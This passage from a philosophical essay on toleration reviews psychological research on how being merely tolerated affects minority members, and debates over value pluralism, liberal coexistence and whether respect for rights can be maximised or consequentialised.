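Many critics object to toleration on behalf of the people being tolerated. Goethe wrote that tolerance should be a temporary attitude that leads to recognition, because "to tolerate means to insult". Kant called the name of tolerance arrogant, and the French revolutionary Mirabeau said that it suggested tyranny, since whoever can grant religious freedom can also take it away. Forst agrees with them about the permission conception, under which minorities must obey in return for protection and remain second-class citizens. The Association for Psychological Science's *Being ‘Merely Tolerated’ May Put Minority Members at Risk* summarises a psychological version of this criticism, that minorities may come to fear that anything they do could upset the majority and lead it to withdraw its permission.

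Psychologists have recently begun to test whether being tolerated harms people. In *Being tolerated and being discriminated against*, Bagci, Verkuyten and colleagues (2020) surveyed 381 LGBTI people, 290 disabled people and 191 Kurds in Turkey. They asked participants how often others disapproved of their identity but put up with them, and how often others treated them unfairly. People who felt tolerated more often tended to report more anxiety and depression (a correlation of 0.17 across the three groups), lower self-worth (−0.19) and lower life satisfaction (−0.16).

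These correlations are weak, but those for discrimination were similar, at 0.17, −0.12 and −0.19. This doesn't show that being tolerated is as harmful as discrimination, because the two experiences were closely correlated (0.68) and unhappy people may notice disapproval more. The surveys also didn't measure how often people felt accepted.

In *Being tolerated*, Cvetkovska, Verkuyten and colleagues (2021) compared being tolerated with being discriminated against and being accepted, in three studies of 1,054 people from ethnic minorities in the United States. In the first study, a survey of 330 people, being tolerated was as strongly associated with negative feelings as being discriminated against (standardised coefficients of 0.22 for both), while being accepted was associated with fewer negative feelings (−0.20). Being tolerated was not reliably associated with self-esteem or life satisfaction.

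In the second study, 315 people recalled an occasion when others had accepted them, tolerated them or discriminated against them, and rated how they had felt on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive feelings averaged 5.84 for acceptance, 3.26 for toleration and 2.43 for discrimination. Negative feelings averaged 2.15, 4.06 and 5.01. On both measures, toleration was much closer to discrimination than to acceptance. However, the researchers discarded 80 answers from people asked about toleration, including 26 that described open discrimination, and some of the remaining memories may have included mild discrimination.

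The third study avoided this problem by asking 409 people to imagine a story. An employee at a mostly white company comes to work on a casual Friday in a T-shirt with symbols of their ethnic group. The boss either compliments the shirt, disapproves but allows it out of a belief in free expression, or forbids it. Compared with people whose boss merely allowed the shirt, those whose boss complimented it expected more positive feelings (a standardised effect of 0.32) and fewer negative ones (−0.17). Those whose boss forbade it expected fewer positive feelings (−0.23) and more negative ones (0.12). But participants expected grudging permission to threaten their self-esteem and sense of belonging as much as a ban would.

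### Playing ball with people who disapprove

Adelman, Yogeeswaran and Verkuyten (2023), in *The unintended consequences of tolerance*, ran four experiments on the experience of being tolerated, three in the United States and one in the Netherlands, with 1,758 people in total. They told each participant that a test had shown them to be "people-oriented", then placed them in an online team with three fictitious "task-oriented" members. The teammates indicated that they welcomed people-oriented colleagues, disapproved of them but would include them, or didn't want to work with them. The team then played a ball-passing game. Accepted and tolerated participants received the ball equally often, while rejected ones stopped receiving it after the first round.

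The table gives the average effects across the four experiments as correlations. By convention, about 0.1 is small, 0.3 is moderate and 0.5 is large.

| Effect of being tolerated on | Compared with rejection | Compared with acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 0.66 | −0.20 |
| Expecting good treatment from the team | 0.28 | −0.30 |
| Willingness to complain | −0.59 | 0.10 |

In these experiments, tolerated people's well-being was much closer to accepted people's than to rejected people's. Cvetkovska and colleagues found the reverse with real memories. The results may differ because most participants in these experiments were white and had belonged to their "minority" for only a few minutes. The rejected participants also missed the game, so their results reflect exclusion as well as dislike. The comparison between toleration and acceptance is cleaner because the only difference was the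 teammates' disapproval.

Adelman and colleagues also tested the claim that toleration discourages people from protesting. In the American experiments, tolerated participants were no more likely to complain than accepted ones, although they felt worse. In one experiment, participants could rate the study on what they thought was a public website, and 9 of 104 tolerated participants gave it a thumbs-down, compared with 8 of 110 accepted and 27 of 104 rejected ones. But in the Dutch experiment, tolerated people did complain more than accepted people. Overall, toleration slightly increased complaints, so the evidence that it silences people is weak. The tolerated participants may have had little to complain about, since their teammates played fairly.

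How people experience toleration also depends on how they were treated before. In *Being tolerated as a minority group member* (2024), 440 people went through the same procedure with two teams, one after the other. Moving from a rejecting team to a tolerating one greatly improved well-being (an effect of 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1), while moving from an accepting team to a tolerating one lowered it slightly (0.04). This fits Adelman and colleagues' historical examples. Jews who fled persecution in western Europe sought out the toleration of Poland and the Ottoman Empire, and some Protestant soldiers in the Dutch revolt against Spain wore medallions saying they would rather live under the Turks than the Pope.

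### Permission or respect?

Most of this research tests the permission conception. In the Turkish surveys, people "endure" the participants. In the T-shirt story, the boss has a principled reason to allow the shirt, but the employee still depends on the boss's decision. The online teammates treat the participant equally in the game, but they present this as something they are willing to put up with, and the participant has no right to it. Cvetkovska and colleagues acknowledge that toleration based on respect or esteem may feel more like acceptance, but say researchers still need to test this. A study could, for example, compare a boss who allows the shirt with a disapproving boss whose employees have all agreed on a rule that protects everyone's clothing, including the boss's own.

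More recent work only partly fills this gap. In *'Are they just putting up with me'?*, Mor, Gündemir and van der Toorn (2025) studied 907 LGBTQ+ people. They say that their definition of toleration is also closer to permission than to respect. Participants associated "identity-blind" organisations, which play down differences between groups, with a stronger sense of being merely tolerated than "identity-conscious" ones, which value those differences. This partly supports Forst's preference for qualitative over formal equality, since an employer can ignore everyone's identity equally and still leave some people feeling unwelcome.

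Renger, Mosa and Passini (2026), in *From Internalized Equality to Tolerance Towards Others*, use the respect conception, but they studied the people who tolerate. In surveys of 194 people in Serbia and 313 in Syria, those who believed more firmly that they had the same rights as everyone else were generally more willing to let minorities live as they wish, teach in schools and stand for office. The exception was toleration of gay people in Syria, where answers varied too little to show much. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* reports that gay and lesbian people in Germany who felt that Muslims respected them as equals had less negative attitudes towards Muslims. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how people feel when someone respects them as equals and openly disapproves of how they live.

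They would probably still mind, because all four conceptions include an objection, and in the ball game disapproval alone lowered people's well-being. The respect conception can remove the dependence that Mirabeau complained of, but it can't remove the disapproval, and nobody has a right to other people's approval. Ben can't make himself like the radios, but he could sell Ada a half share in the garage, and then her evenings there would no longer depend on his goodwill.

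## The case from the plurality of values

Ben thinks Ada's hobby of restoring radios is a mistake, but he puts up with it. A value pluralist might reply that it isn't a mistake, because restoring radios and playing Haydn could both be worthwhile in ways that no common measure can rank. Value pluralists hold that there are several basic values that can't be reduced to one. Many also think this is a reason to leave people free to choose between those values, but that inference is harder to justify than it looks.

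### Disagreement and conflict

Disagreement about values shows little by itself, since people also disagree about the age of the Earth, and some of them are wrong.

Rawls made the stronger claim that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about religion and the good life for as long as they are free to think. He attributed this to the *burdens of judgment*: the evidence is complicated, people weigh it differently, the concepts are vague, and everyone judges from a different experience of life. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) argued that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society agreed on one religion or view of the good life. But reasonable people can also disagree about a question that has one right answer, as when two jurors hear the same evidence and disagree about whether the defendant committed the crime.

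In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his inaugural lecture at Oxford in 1958, Isaiah Berlin argued that people have many ultimate ends and that some of these conflict in principle. The conflict is between the values themselves, so it could exist even if everybody agreed about everything. Jean-Paul Sartre described a pupil whose own values conflicted when he had to choose between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with the mother who depended on him.

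Pluralists think goods such as liberty and justice really are good, whatever a particular culture thinks of them, so they are not relativists. Berlin's evidence for pluralism was ordinary experience. Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, concedes that no argument proves pluralism conclusively, but adds that we often feel a real loss even when we are confident we chose well. That feeling is weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who much prefers vanilla ice cream may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate. Her regret suggests the chocolate offered something the vanilla didn't, but she had no trouble ranking the two options.

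### A lawyer or a clarinettist

Pluralists therefore need a separate argument that some options cannot be ranked. The best-known one uses an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose Carla could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and the law firm then offers her an extra £1,000 a year.

1. Before the offer, the legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
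2. The legal career with the extra pay is better than the legal career without it.
3. Even with the extra pay, the legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other.
5. So the original careers are not equally good, and neither is better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose Carla is choosing between law and another career, and neither seems better. Some philosophers think one may well be better, and Carla just doesn't know enough to tell which. Others think "better" is vague. Just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, "better" may have borderline cases, in which it is neither true nor false that law is the better career.

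The American philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the conclusion but denies that such options are beyond comparison. She thinks they can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument starts with a hopeless sculptor, who is clearly less creative than Mozart, and moves through a series of slightly better sculptors until it reaches Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small improvement could make a sculptor impossible to compare with Mozart, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. But similar reasoning leads to the false conclusion that nobody ever goes bald, since losing one hair never seems to make the difference.

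Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that we can also reverse the argument. Someone who is certain that any two options are equal unless one is better can infer from the first step that the careers are equal, and then use the extra pay to reject the fourth step. That seems hard to accept, because we rely on the fourth step whenever we reason from one comparison to another. Still, Raleigh is right that we can't tell from the example alone which assumption to give up.

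### Choosing without a best option

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people can rank any two options, so incommensurability is a serious problem for it. If we give Carla's two original careers the same number, the extra pay puts law ahead. If we give them different numbers, one career is better from the start. Neither result fits her judgement. If Carla's music and Esther's prayers are also incommensurable, there may be no correct total for the housemates to use in deciding what to do with the spare room.

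This doesn't defeat every kind of maximising. Amartya Sen distinguishes *optimising*, which means choosing something at least as good as every alternative, from *maximising*, which only means choosing something that is not worse than any alternative. Carla can't optimise, but she can maximise by rejecting the legal career without the extra pay and choosing either the better-paid one or the clarinet. Similarly, if Ben can use the same money to give each of the strangers more of what they value, he should. A consequentialist can therefore be a pluralist and promote several values at once. But the more of her options are incommensurable, the fewer she can rule out, and the less guidance her theory gives.

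Maximising of this kind can also go wrong over time. Suppose Carla chooses the clarinet, leaves it for a legal job slightly worse than the one she turned down, and then returns to music in an orchestra slightly worse than her first. Neither move was to something worse than what she had at the time, but she has ended up worse off than when she began. John Broome replies that when she chose music over law, she also chose it over inferior legal jobs. She may change her mind, but then she has to disown her earlier choice. This seems sensible, but it means a maximiser must consider what she has already chosen as well as what is now on offer.

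Caspar Hare describes a similar puzzle about risk. A coin toss will decide Carla's career, and she can choose between two schemes. Under the generous scheme, heads makes her a lawyer and tails a clarinettist, with a small bonus either way. Under the ordinary scheme, heads makes her a clarinettist and tails a lawyer, with no bonus. The generous scheme looks better because it gives her the same chance of each career plus a bonus. But however the coin lands, the schemes give her different careers, and neither result is better than the other, even with the bonus. Hare thinks she should choose the generous scheme anyway. If he is right, one gamble can be a better choice than another even though its result is no better however the coin lands.

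Raz also thought some relationships depend on refusing to make certain comparisons. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thought someone willing to put a price on companionship is not capable of having it. He denied that people are indignant because companionship is worth more than money, since those who choose the money needn't be acting against reason. If he is right, asking Esther how much money would make up for losing her prayers may fail to measure what they mean to her and only show her that the person asking has misunderstood.

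### From plural values to liberty

Berlin thought that people value freedom so highly because they have to choose between conflicting ends. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have many ultimate ends, and some of them conflict in principle, not just because time or money is short.
2. So no possible society could fully achieve them all, and no single formula can settle every conflict.
3. People therefore have to choose between ends, and they lose something valuable whichever they choose.
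4. If a perfect harmony were possible, the freedom to choose would lose its central importance once we reached it, and any sacrifice of freedom could seem justified on the way.
5. Since it is impossible, the freedom to choose has lasting value, and nobody can justify suppressing it as the price of a final harmony.

Berlin thought that we must weigh liberty against equality, justice, happiness, security and public order, rather than always put it first. He pointed out that we limit liberty when we make children go to school and forbid public executions.

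His argument works well against a revolutionary who imprisons dissenters for the sake of a future in which nobody will have to give anything up. It works less well against a ruler who admits that censorship sacrifices liberty but thinks public order is worth it. She agrees that somebody has to choose between the two, and she thinks it should be her.

The political theorist George Crowder made an objection of this kind in 1994. If liberty is one incommensurable value among many, a pluralist can always ask why we shouldn't choose the illiberal option. Crowder thought that reasons alone cannot settle such a choice, so people must fall back on their own preferences.

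In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) replied that Crowder had confused two claims. Pluralists deny that reason requires one value to take priority in every conflict, while allowing that there can be good reasons for putting one value first in a particular case. Crowder himself later gave the example of a judge at a trial, who should put justice before loyalty, and a parent watching her child's football match, who may do the opposite. Berlin and Williams added that a general rule, such as "justice always comes first", is no more rational than a judgement about the case at hand, and that people are at least as likely to disagree about the rule. So a liberal can think that liberty matters more than order here and now while accepting that liberty is only one value among others.

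This shows that a pluralist can consistently be a liberal, but not that pluralism gives her a reason to be one. The reasons for preferring liberty to order in a particular country have to come from facts about that country and how much liberty matters there. *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* and *A Liberal Pluralism* (2013) both reject the attempt by another pluralist, William Galston, to derive liberalism from pluralism. The second also criticises Crowder, because he had changed his mind by then.

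Crowder now argues that taking pluralism seriously means taking the full range of human values seriously, and that liberal societies let people pursue more of those values than other societies do. He also thinks that people who have to choose between incommensurable goods need to be able to think for themselves. He borrows from the political scientist Christian Welzel the idea that modern prosperity makes freedom more valuable, because people who no longer struggle to survive want more control over their lives.

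The appeal to prosperity seems the most promising, but it doesn't depend on pluralism. The argument about range needs the further premise that a society is better for containing more values. A pluralist could still prefer a society that achieves a few values exceptionally well. A closed monastic community, for example, offers goods that would disappear if its members kept all their options open.

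### Worthwhile options

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz connected pluralism and liberty through autonomy, which he understood as being part author of one's own life. An autonomous person needs the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. Raz imagined a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on, but who can decide only things like when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. Nobody is coercing him, but he cannot shape his life.

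The variety of options matters more than their number. A buyer choosing among a hundred identical houses has less of a choice than one choosing between a town flat and a farm. The options must also be worth choosing, since a woman whose only alternative to a decent job is to starve isn't autonomous when she takes the job. So Raz thought that people can live autonomously only where there are many different worthwhile ways to live, and that governments should help keep them available. On this view, Ben's respect for Ada's autonomy could include wanting the flea market to survive, as well as staying out of her garage.

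Raz also concluded that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A murderer is no better for having thought of his crime himself. Worthless options therefore deserve less protection than worthwhile ones, and a government may discourage them, for example by taxing them or subsidising something better. Raz opposed using prison to stop people from pursuing worthless but harmless things, because prison takes away their good options along with the bad ones.

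Raz gives weaker protection to Waldron's lottery winner, who has a right to waste his money on champagne. The winner may keep his freedom because of what coercion would do to the rest of his life, but the champagne itself gives little reason to leave him alone. This is plausible in extreme cases but more worrying for Ada, because Raz fully protects her hobby of restoring radios only if it is worthwhile, and Ben thinks it isn't. Raz would say that the hobby's worth doesn't depend on Ben's opinion. But if Ben ran the government, he would have to act on his opinion, and officials are often wrong about other people's pleasures.

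Raz responded to the worry that some people live well in traditions they never chose. He argued that people in a modern society, where they are expected to choose their own jobs, homes and spouses, can do well only if they are autonomous. This is true of most people in such a society, but less clearly true of those in a mostly content religious community that arranges its members' marriages and work.

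### Living together without agreeing

Suppose such a community takes its daughters out of school at age eleven. Rawls, the British philosopher John Gray and the political theorist Chandran Kukathas all start from the fact that people differ deeply about how to live, but they disagree about what the community's neighbours may do.

Rawls hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people support the same basic rights for different moral reasons. In his main example, one group believes faith must be free, another follows a liberal philosophy like Kant's or Mill's, and a third thinks fair cooperation normally outweighs any values that conflict with it. To tell such a consensus from a truce, he asked whether each group would still support everyone's rights if it became dominant. Sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants would have failed this test, because both thought a ruler should suppress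 heresy.

Rawls thought that a truce could grow into a consensus because most people's beliefs are only loosely connected. People can come to value free institutions first and adjust their doctrines later, as the Catholic Church did when it endorsed religious freedom in 1965. Rawls avoided relying on value pluralism because reasonable people disagree about it too. He also doubted that utilitarians could join the consensus, because restricting a few people's liberty might sometimes maximise total welfare.

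*Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* objects that reasonable people disagree about politics as well as religion, and that the political principles they share are few and abstract. For example, almost everyone in a democracy supports freedom of conscience, but they disagree about whether it lets parents take a child out of school. Rawls accepted that only a few political questions have generally acceptable answers. He wanted schools to teach all children their basic rights, including the right to leave their religion, so he would probably say that the child must stay in school at least long enough to learn them.

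Gray thinks that even this requires too much agreement. In a passage from *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *Jake Gray on the Two Faces of Liberalism*, he distinguishes liberalism that prescribes one ideal regime for everyone from liberalism that seeks "terms of peace among different ways of life". He prefers the second, which he calls *modus vivendi*. He argues that because values are plural, many kinds of regime can be legitimate, as long as they meet minimal standards of decency. The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that Singapore, which forbids missionary work, has recently avoided religious strife better than some liberal states, perhaps partly because of this ban.

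The Ottoman Empire is an older example. Mahoney, in *Liberalism and Toleration*, writes that it let religious communities run their own marriage and family law but taxed Muslims less than Christians. Mahoney considers this deficient by liberal standards, but points out that the United States treated Native Americans far worse in the nineteenth century.

Peace is valuable in almost every way of life, so Gray has good reason to emphasise it. But a pluralist can no more give automatic priority to peace than to liberty, and some terms of peace are bad for people who had no part in negotiating them. If the leaders of two communities agree not to interfere with each other's schools, the agreement may be stable and still leave the girls unable to read. A writer in Prospect's *What is a liberal society* raises a similar case against Gray and admits to not even knowing what basis to decide it on.

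### Who is free to leave?

Kukathas bases his account on freedom of association. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he compares a free society to a group of islands, each with its own authority, in a sea of mutual toleration. People may form communities and live by their own consciences, even if the results are illiberal. A community has authority over its members only because they accept it, so it must let them leave. But neither the state nor its neighbours may force it to adopt liberal values. Kukathas accepts that some communities would then leave children unschooled, arrange marriages or refuse blood transfusions.

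The obvious objection is that children never chose to join. Adult dissenters may also find it very hard to leave if it means losing their family, their home and their work. Hutterite colonies, for example, are Christian communities that hold their property in common. One colony expelled members who had joined another church, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim to a share of its assets. They were free to live elsewhere, but they had to start again with almost nothing.

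Kukathas replies that a choice can be free even when it means giving up a great deal. He also thinks a state with the power to correct every community's injustices is more dangerous than the communities themselves. Australian governments, for example, took Aboriginal children from their families for much of the twentieth century, and many officials believed they were helping. When power is spread among many communities, one authority's mistakes do less damage.

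This is a serious reason to limit what the state may do to minorities, and it may be enough for an adult who understands what she would lose by leaving, but not for an eleven-year-old. Kukathas says that a community's authority depends on its members' acceptance, but a girl who can't read, has no money and has never heard that she may leave can hardly accept or refuse it. Someone who takes freedom of association seriously should therefore want her to stay in school until she can make that choice, even if her parents object.

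## Whether respect can itself be maximised

Someone who wants the girl kept in school and someone who wants her community left alone can both say they respect people's choices. A consequentialist might therefore suggest treating respect as one of the goods and doing whatever produces the most of it. If that works, much of the dispute between promoting and honouring disappears, because anyone who cares about respect should want to maximise it.

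### One theft to prevent five

Nozick considered a version of this idea, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", that would minimise violations of rights instead of unhappiness. Suppose a gang plans to steal the radios of five other collectors and will drop the plan only if Ben steals Ada's for them. The six thefts are equally serious and have no other effects. A utilitarian of rights in Ben's position would steal Ada's radio. Nozick rejected the view because he took rights to be side constraints, as Brown notes in *Consequentialize This* (2011).

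It is hard to argue against consequentialism by naming a value it has overlooked. In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling (1998) imagine a critic complaining that consequentialists fail to respect persons. The consequentialist agrees that disrespect is very bad, adds it to her list of evils, and asks what to do when treating one person disrespectfully would spare two others the same treatment. They call this move the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner" because it can suck up any value a critic puts forward.

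Philosophers call the resulting puzzle the paradox of deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. If theft is so bad that Ben mustn't steal even to do a lot of good, why shouldn't he steal once to prevent five thefts? He can't answer that Ada's rights matter more than the other collectors', since they all have the same rights.

Hurley points out in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* that the consequentializing argument conflates two claims: that the world is better, other things being equal, if it contains more respect, and that the right act is whichever produces the most respect. A believer in side constraints can accept the first claim and reject the second. If respect limits what Ben may do to improve the world, the limit still applies when the improvement would be more respect.

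That makes the constraint consistent, but it doesn't explain it. One explanation is that rights are claims against particular people. All six collectors have a claim against Ben that he not rob them, and he meets all six claims by refusing. The gang will break five claims, but those are claims against the gang.

McNaughton and Rawling favour an account of this kind, taken from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. Ross complained that consequentialists recognise only one morally important relation between people, that one can benefit another. But people are also each other's creditors, friends and children, and each of these relations brings its own duties. McNaughton and Rawling suggest that constraints might rest on a relation that everyone shares, such as common humanity. They admit that they can't derive constraints from anything more basic, but reply that consequentialists haven't explained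 why morality should be concerned only with increasing value. This is a fair reply, though it won't persuade anyone who finds the paradox troubling.

### Being inviolable

The American philosophers Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel argued that constraints give people a valuable status, which Nagel called inviolability. A person is inviolable if it is impermissible to treat her in certain ways, even to stop others from treating more people that way. She keeps this status even if someone does treat her that way. Nagel wrote that besides the evil of people being harmed in these ways, it would be "an additional and independent evil" for such harm to be permissible.

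If Ben may rob Ada to prevent five thefts, then all six collectors are people whom others may rob if that prevents enough thefts. If he may not, the gang robs five of them and wrongs them by doing so, but all six keep their status as people whom others may not rob to prevent a larger number of thefts. A utilitarian of rights can't give them that status by preventing thefts, because the status depends on what is permissible, not on how many thefts occur.

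McNaughton and Rawling consider three ways to read this argument. On one reading, people have a stronger sense of their own worth when their society accepts that they are inviolable. But then Ben should rob Ada if that would spread the belief. On another, inviolability is valuable in itself, so we should adopt a morality that includes it. But adopting a morality can't make people inviolable, any more than ignoring a duty can remove it. We would also have to weigh the value of the status against the extra thefts, and few people who believe in rights want them to depend on that comparison.

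Nagel rejected both readings. He meant that people are already inviolable, and that we can see this because everyone would be worse off otherwise. McNaughton and Rawling object that something can be good without being true. A world without suffering would be good, but people suffer. Nagel conceded that inferring what is true from what would be good is a curious way to argue, but said it might have a place in ethics, where the conclusion is moral rather than factual. He also conceded that the argument looks circular, since "inviolability" seems to be another name for having rights.

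The American philosopher Shelly Kagan raised another difficulty, which is that a morality without constraints also gives people a status. If Ben may rob Ada to protect the other five, then each collector is important enough for others to break the usual rules on her behalf. To show that inviolability is the higher status, Kamm and Nagel would probably have to say that Ada has authority over her own life and possessions. But that claim would support the constraint without any appeal to the value of inviolability. Their argument is more useful against the suspicion that Ben must care less about the five than about Ada, because he would also refuse to rob any of the five to protect others.

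### What Ben is aiming at

Pettit thinks honouring amounts to promoting an agent-relative good. If so, Ben is promoting his own respectful conduct when he refuses to rob Ada, and he disagrees with the utilitarian of rights only about whether everyone should promote the same thing.

In *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability*, Pettit argues that Ben's position has a cost. The argument applies to Ben roughly as follows:

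1. If it is right for Ben not to steal, it is right for anyone in similar circumstances not to steal.
2. Judging an act to be right gives a person a reason to prefer that it happen.
3. So Ben has a reason to prefer that he not steal, and the same kind of reason to prefer, of each member of the gang, that he not steal.
4. By stealing once, Ben could satisfy the preference about the others at the expense of the preference about himself.
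5. If he still refuses, he gives special importance to his own conduct, which goes against the spirit of judging everyone alike.

Pettit thinks Ben can avoid the problem only by treating "right" more like "prudent". Ben can agree that it would be prudent for a rival buyer to get to the flea market early without having any reason to want her to. He would likewise have to say that the rightness of someone else's honesty gives him no reason to prefer it. Pettit considers this a serious drawback, but not necessarily a decisive one.

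It may be smaller than he suggests. A tennis player can think her opponent owes it to the spectators to try her hardest, and still hope her opponent has a bad day. Ben also has another reason to want the gang to stop, because thefts hurt the collectors. He needs to deny only that this is why he leaves Ada's radios alone, since he does that because they are hers.

### Respect as a consequence

Pettit, a consequentialist, wants to include respect among the consequences of what people do. Most consequentialists count what an act causes and what it amounts to in the circumstances, such as breaking a promise. Pettit also counts what depends on the disposition behind the act.

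Suppose a colleague helps you move into a flat. If he only wants to win your favour, you get only the help. If he acts out of friendship, you also get his friendship, because he would have helped even if he had been in a bad mood or helping had been inconvenient. Pettit compares this to an air conditioner that keeps a room at 20 degrees and would have done so even on a hotter day.

Pettit (2023) applies the same analysis to respect in *A Morality Fit for Humans*. He says that to give someone respect, you must let her make her own decisions *because* she is a distinct, autonomous person. If Ben leaves the radios alone only because theft would not maximise the good today, Ada keeps her radios but doesn't get his respect. So a consequentialist who wants to produce respect can't decide each case by calculation. Pettit recommends acting out of respect by default and reconsidering when a "red flag"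 goes up, for example when respecting a parent's decisions would mean letting him beat his child.

Pettit also uses this analysis against the utilitarianism of rights. He asks how one person's disrespect could make others respectful, since it would have to change their dispositions as well as their behaviour. This is a good point about the gang, who wouldn't respect anyone more after calling off the thefts. But the thefts would still be bad, and a consequentialist has to count them. Ben might also be able to protect respect that already exists. Suppose five considerate people are about to join a cult that will teach them to despise outsiders, and Ben can stop them only by manipulating a sixth person. Manipulating her would leave more respect in the world.

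Hurley presses this difficulty in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good*, the 2015 book in which Pettit developed the theory. If Ben stops acting respectfully whenever disrespect would do more good, he doesn't have the disposition Pettit says we value. He could have it if he reconsidered only in emergencies, but then he would sometimes act wrongly by Pettit's standard.

Hurley also doubts that reliability across circumstances makes such goods valuable. If a procedure like the one in *A Clockwork Orange* conditioned a stranger to do you favours more reliably than your friends do, you wouldn't have gained a friend. Pettit can answer that friendship and respect also require acting for the right reasons. That seems true, but it makes Ben's reason for leaving the radios alone at least as important as his reliability.

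In *Consequentialism and Robust Goods*, Andrić (2019) argues that Pettit's theory of value itself implies very implausible value judgements. To see how it might, suppose Ben never reads Ada's letters, but would if someone offered him £10,000, which nobody ever does. Pettit has to say that Ada would enjoy a greater good if Ben were the sort of brother who would refuse the money, and she might well agree. But if we add this good to the others, enough of it could outweigh someone's broken arm, even though it makes no difference to what happens to anybody. Pettit could give it very little weight, but that would fit badly with the importance he attaches to respect.

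### Six people's autonomy

Richard Chappell, who co-wrote the defence of utilitarianism that used the antivenom example, makes a simpler proposal. He argues that a consequentialist can value autonomy directly, by treating people as the final authority on what is good in their own lives, even when they choose imprudently. A consequentialist who did this would not want to push Ada into viola lessons, but would not have to accept side constraints either.

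Chappell illustrates this with the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. People often say that respecting autonomy means letting the man decide what happens to his body, but Chappell points out that they never say the same about the five. All six want to go on living, and pushing the man lets five of them do so instead of one. Chappell still favours strong rights against interference, because he expects people's lives to go better in a society that has them.

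If autonomy means getting to live the life you have chosen, he is right that pushing the man produces more of it. But believers in constraints usually mean the authority to decide what others may do with what is yours. The five have this authority over their own bodies, so nobody may push them off a bridge, but it doesn't extend to the man's body. Everyone can have this authority at once, because everyone can refrain from interfering with everyone else. If the five were instead entitled to rescue by any means necessary, their claims would conflict with the man's.

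This gives believers in constraints a coherent idea of autonomy that doesn't imply that we should push. But it doesn't show that we should care more about this kind of autonomy than about Chappell's. He can still ask why pushing someone in front of a trolley violates their autonomy while leaving them in front of one doesn't.

### Rewriting the ban on lying

Some philosophers think that consequentialists needn't argue against constraints, because they can *consequentialise* them. To consequentialise a theory is to rank outcomes so that always bringing about the highest-ranked outcome available gives the same verdicts as the theory. The basic method is to take whatever features of acts the theory treats as important and count them as features of outcomes. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the consequentialiser ranks outcomes lower when they contain broken promises.

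That isn't enough for constraints. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. Two broken promises are worse than one, so an impartial ranking favours Abe's breaking his. Consequentialisers therefore usually give each agent a separate ranking. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, an absolute ban on lying becomes roughly the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

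The table applies a similar method to the earlier case in which Ben can stop five of Ada's friends, including Femi, from each telling her a lie, but only by telling her one himself.

| | Ben lies | Ben tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Lies Ben tells | 1 | 0 |
| Lies Femi tells | 0 | 1 |
| Lies the other four tell | 0 | 4 |
| Total lies | 1 | 5 |
| Ranking by total | Better | Worse |
| Ben's ranking | Worse | Better |
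| Femi's ranking | Better | Worse |

Ben ranks every outcome in which he lies below every outcome in which he doesn't, and he considers other people's lies only to break ties. If he chooses the best available outcome by this ranking, he tells the truth and Ada hears five lies. Like the aim "that I do not lie", the ranking must also refer to the time of choice.

The encyclopedia distinguishes three motives for this exercise. Some philosophers are compelled by the idea that one may always bring about the best outcome, and want to keep it without accepting that Ben should lie. Others, such as James Dreier, think that theories with the same verdicts are the same theory in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Others, such as Seth Lazar, just want a convenient way to apply decision theory to constraints.

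### Theories that resist

Brown argues that some theories cannot be consequentialised. He takes consequentialists to hold that there is exactly one thing, *the* good, that everyone ought to maximise. More precisely, they hold that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right if and only if its outcome ranks at least as high as the outcome of every available alternative. Brown proves that a theory fits this definition only if it meets three conditions.

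*Agent neutrality* means that which outcomes are right to choose doesn't depend on who is choosing. The ban on lying violates this, because Ben and Femi ought to choose differently if each had to choose between the two outcomes in the table. One might reply that both should maximise the same thing, "the good relative to the agent", just as two runners both aim to win. Brown answers that too many rankings would then fit the theory. No choice depends on how Ben's position in one outcome compares with Femi's in another, so we could rearrange those comparisons without changing what anyone ought to do, and no single ranking would be the good.

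Consequentialisers could accept that each person has a different good to maximise, but they would then give up the common aim that made consequentialism distinctive. Nathan Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues instead that constraints are consistent with agent-neutral value.

*No moral dilemmas* requires that at least one available act is always right. Suppose a theory absolutely forbids breaking promises, and Ben has promised to be in two places at once. The theory makes whatever he does wrong, but any complete ranking of a finite set of outcomes has at least one at the top, and maximising would make it right to bring that outcome about. Some philosophers suggest ranking outcomes in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that each has another above it. Brown's definition excludes this, and it is hard to see how any outcome in a circle could be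 best.

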